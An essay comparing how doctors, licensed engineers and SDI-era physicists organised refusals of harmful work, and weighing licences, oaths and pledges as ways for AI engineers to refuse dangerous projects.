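The United States has roughly a million doctors, and an execution needs one or two. Even if 99.99% of them refused, about 100 would still be available. If an AI model needs 1,000 engineers and only 5,000 people have the skills, the project stops once more than 80% refuse. That is a very high share, but fewer refusals could still slow the work.

The power to exclude people from a profession matters because it can make obeying a harmful order more expensive than refusing it. If an engineer thinks refusing carries a 20% chance of dismissal, and dismissal would cost her $500,000, her expected loss from refusing is $100,000. If obeying could cost her a licence worth $3 million in future earnings, obeying becomes more expensive once the chance of losing the licence exceeds 3.3%. A licensing board would therefore need to catch only a small share of violators. But if the only penalty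 is expulsion from a society whose membership is worth $1,000 to her, even certain expulsion wouldn't outweigh the risk to her job.

### Doctors and executions

The American Medical Association (AMA) has opposed doctors' participation in executions since 1980. The AMA's *Capital Punishment* (2022) sets out an unusually precise rule. A doctor must not directly cause a prisoner's death, help or supervise someone else who does, or do anything that could automatically cause an execution. Doctors may still relieve a condemned prisoner's suffering before the execution, for example with tranquillisers the prisoner asks for, or certify a death that someone else has declared.

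Many doctors were nonetheless unaware of the AMA's rules on lethal injection or willing to break them. Farber and colleagues surveyed a random sample of practising doctors for *Physicians' willingness to participate in the process of lethal injection* (2001). Of those who replied, 41% said they would do at least one of eight acts that the AMA forbids, and 25% said they would do five or more. Only 3% knew of any guidelines on the subject.

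The AMA can't do much about violations. It can expel a member but not take away a licence, and only about a fifth of American doctors belonged to it when Alper (2009) examined the rules in *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions*. State medical boards do control licences, but Alper found that no board had ever disciplined a doctor for taking part in a lethal injection, even though doctors had helped with hundreds.

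States that wanted doctors at executions protected them from discipline by medical boards. After opponents of the death penalty filed a complaint in 1994, Illinois passed a law to stop its board from punishing doctors who took part, and other states followed. At least eight states declared that lethal injection is not the practice of medicine, which puts it outside the boards' authority. Many states keep the doctors' identities secret. When North Carolina's board warned in 2007 that it might discipline participants, the state's prison department sued and won.

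The norm has still made some executions harder to carry out. In February 2006 a federal judge ruled that California could execute Michael Morales only with a qualified anaesthetist present. American Medical News (2006) reported that two volunteered but backed out at the last moment. California has not executed anyone since, though later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium also contributed. According to Relias Media's *MDs who observe executions challenged*, prison officials elsewhere said that complaints to medical boards had led some doctors to stop attending executions, so complaints can apparently deter people even when they fail.

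The certifying board for anaesthetists later adopted the stronger penalty of revoking the certification of members who take part, which some ethicists thought went too far (Medical Xpress (2011)). Many hospitals require certification, although it is not a licence.

States conceal who takes part in executions, so nobody can measure how much the AMA's rule has reduced doctors' participation. The rule has probably left states with fewer doctors to choose from, but that does not necessarily mean fewer executions. In May 2026 Tennessee called off an execution after staff spent more than an hour trying to set up intravenous lines. The prisoner's lawyers named the doctor responsible, who had no hospital privileges and had testified that he last placed a central line, a tube into a large vein, around 2013. The governor said the remaining executions would go ahead without changes, according to the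 Death Penalty Information Center's *Tennessee Gov. Bill Lee Says Lethal Injection Executions Will Proceed as Scheduled* (2026).

### Why software engineers don't need a licence

Licensed engineers' duty to put public safety first is broader than the AMA's rule, but the law often gives engineers more control over the work. A building project may need a licensed engineer's seal, so a developer can't simply hand the drawings to someone without a licence.

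The seal also makes clear who is responsible. In 1981, walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer argued that each person in the design process was responsible only for his own part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee rejected this and held that whoever seals the final design is responsible for all of its structure. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes the same rule for AI, where teams that prepare data, train models and test them can easily blame one another.

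Hardly any American software engineers have taken the chance to become licensed. Texas began licensing them in 1998, and a national exam followed in 2013. The country had well over a million software developers, but 81 people took the exam in its first five sittings, according to NCEES, the national council of engineering licensing boards. NCEES ended the exam after April 2019.

The main reason is that software engineers could work without a licence. Most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, and few customers ask who wrote the code. Candidates for the exam also had to pass a general engineering test first, and IEEE-USA explains that many competent software engineers lacked a suitable background for it. The profession was also divided over licensing. In 1999 the ACM opposed it as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable.

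The ACM relies on a code of ethics instead. Its members must avoid harm and report signs that a system is dangerous, and may need to "blow the whistle" if their superiors do nothing. Members of the IEEE, the main international society of electrical and electronics engineers, must put the public's safety, health and welfare first and promptly disclose dangers. Both societies can investigate complaints and expel members, but an engineer doesn't need to belong to either to get or keep a job at a frontier lab. Sharma points out that American courts don't recognise malpractice in computing, partly because the field has no licensing laws or enforceable code.

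### Scientists who pledged to refuse

Scientists have sometimes organised refusals without a licensing body. In 1983 President Reagan called for a shield against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". In 1985 four physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. Nadis (1988), in *After the Boycott*, reports later totals of more than 7,000 signers in the United States and 12,000 worldwide. The American signers included 57% of the faculty in the 20 top-rated physics departments.

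Professors could look for other grants, but employees of industrial and government laboratories had little control over where their funding came from, so for them a pledge could have amounted to a promise to resign. Instead, more than 2,100 of them signed a letter to Congress criticising SDI. Engineers at AI companies are in much the same position as these laboratory staff.

SDI officials disagreed about the boycott's effect. A spokesman said in 1987 that there had been "absolutely no impact". James Ionson, who ran the office that funded university research, said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". But the programme's director, General James Abrahamson, had admitted in 1986 that the campaign was "having a lot of impact" because it was winning over people whose support he wanted.

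The boycott probably did more to discredit SDI than to deprive it of labour. The administration proposed an SDI budget of $5.7 billion for 1988, nearly six times what the government spent in 1983, though Congress was trying to cut $2 billion from it. A congressional aide told Nadis it was impossible to separate the boycott's influence from that of the many critical technical reports. Nadis was writing for the magazine *Science for the People*, which sympathised with the boycott, but he quoted officials who dismissed it.

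David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in 1985 from an advisory panel for the Strategic Defense Initiative that paid him $1,000 a day. He shared Reagan's wish to make nuclear weapons obsolete, and said there was nothing he would rather work on. He objected on professional grounds. He had experience with weapons software and concluded that nobody could make a missile shield trustworthy. Parnas argued that there would be no programme if everyone who knew this refused to take part. That is true only if too few people with the necessary skills disagreed with him.

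A more recent pledge, the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), concerns AI directly. Its signatories promised that they would not help to develop, build, trade or use such weapons, or support others in doing so. At its launch, it had been signed by 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind. The total has since reached 5,218.

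Signers face no penalty for breaking the pledge, and nobody decides what counts as a breach. Elon Musk signed it, and in February 2026 two of his companies, SpaceX and xAI, were competing in a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Whether this broke the pledge depends on what the drones would do without a human decision, which is hard to establish because the contest is secretive. Nobody has counted the people who turned down weapons work because they had signed.

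### How machine learning compares

| Condition | Doctors and executions | Licensed structural engineers | SDI pledge | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear forbidden act | Yes, a short list | Approving an unsafe design | Taking SDI money | For a few uses only |
| Power to exclude violators | Boards have it, but states block its use | Yes | None | None |
| Few substitutes | No, because one or two doctors are enough | Yes, where the law requires a seal | No | Only for rare skills |
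| Protection for people who refuse | Executions are rarely part of a doctor's job | A replacement has the same duty | Better for professors than for employees | Weak |

Building autonomous weapons comes closest to an act that a professional duty could clearly forbid, and AI researchers overwhelmingly oppose working on them. A rule about catastrophic risk is much harder to write. Speeding up a training run looks the same whether or not the finished model will be dangerous, and colleagues may disagree about whether it will be. A rule about procedure would be easier to apply. For example, engineers could agree never to release a model that had failed their company's safety tests. But that rule would give companies a reason to set easier tests, so an outside body would have to set the standard.

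Everyday harms present a similar difficulty. Nearly everyone in the field would condemn a hiring model built to reject women, but far fewer would agree on how large an accidental gap between men and women should stop a launch.

Building a frontier model takes many more people than carrying out an execution, so refusals should be more effective. Automation could remove that advantage. If 5,000 people are qualified and a model needs 1,000 engineers, 80% would have to refuse before the lab ran short. If AI tools cut the number needed to 100, that share would rise to 98%.

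### Proposals for licences and oaths

Sharma has the most detailed plan. American engineers would need a federal licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to complete standard training and follow technical and ethical rules, and they could be sued for malpractice or lose their licence. Sharma says this would protect them in the way doctors are protected, since a hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if their care would suffer. Similarly, if the profession forbade releasing the weights of very capable models, Meta could not order its engineers to release them.

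The British Computer Society (BCS) wants a public register for people in high-stakes AI roles, who could be struck off like doctors. It made the proposal before Britain's 2024 election, with the Post Office scandal in mind. In that scandal, faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of hundreds of innocent people. Graham Turner writes in *Should Unethical AI Bosses Be 'Struck Off' Like Doctors?* that the proposal would also hold executives to account. This matters because a professional duty achieves little if it applies to engineers but not to their managers.

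Other reformers prefer an oath. OCTAI, a group at the University of Oxford, has drafted one in its *Oxford Oath and open letter text*. People who take it would promise to work with humility, be honest about what they build and "build with restraint". In an accompanying letter, the group acknowledges that people differ widely in their power to speak out. The oath may encourage reflection, but it doesn't forbid any specific act or include a penalty, so it gives an engineer little to cite when refusing a manager's order.

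### Would a duty to refuse do more good than harm?

A binding duty would weaken the replaceability argument. An engineer who refuses alone may be replaced by someone less careful, but if every qualified replacement has the same duty, the company has to change the project or abandon it. Refusing would also become less personal, because she could tell her manager that the rules forbid the work without accusing anyone of bad judgement.

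These advantages depend on agreement about which work is wrong. Physics Today describes a 1986 telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen American physicists, in which 54% called SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed. Yet 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it, which the pledge ruled out. If a professional body had made the pledge compulsory, it would have punished people for research that most of their colleagues supported. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina was deeply concerned about SDI's goals but urged extreme caution about putting pressure on colleagues. Frontier AI divides practitioners at least as much, since some think building it carefully is the best way to prevent a catastrophe.

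A refusal norm can also drive careful people away from work that will happen anyway. Alper cites David Waisel, an anaesthetist who thinks doctors should be allowed at executions because banning them "increases the chances of a botched execution". The same could happen in AI if conscientious engineers left a military project and the remaining staff tested it less thoroughly. This objection is strongest where a few willing people can continue the work, and weaker where the work can't go ahead without those who refuse or where their presence mainly makes a bad project look respectable.

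Some critics would also ask who gave engineers the right to decide. Polls in the mid-1980s suggested that a slight majority of Americans thought Star Wars was a good idea, while most physicists opposed it. North Carolina's supreme court used similar reasoning when it stopped the medical board from punishing doctors for taking part in executions. The legislature had created both the board and the death penalty law, so the board could not overrule it. A licensing body that forbids a whole profession to do lawful work has something close to a veto, whereas an individual who declines a job isn't overruling anyone. Sharma suggests that the law should decide who sits on the board and reserve some seats for the public. Legislators could also approve the list of forbidden acts, though they probably wouldn't include work that the government wants.

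Finally, a duty gives an advantage to competitors who don't accept it. A national licence would not bind engineers abroad, and a voluntary pledge doesn't bind rivals who haven't taken it. Governments could reduce the first problem by requiring a licensed engineer to approve any AI product sold in their country, since foreign developers who wanted to sell there would have to comply too. But this would not cover foreign armies, or a model that a company uses only to build its successor.
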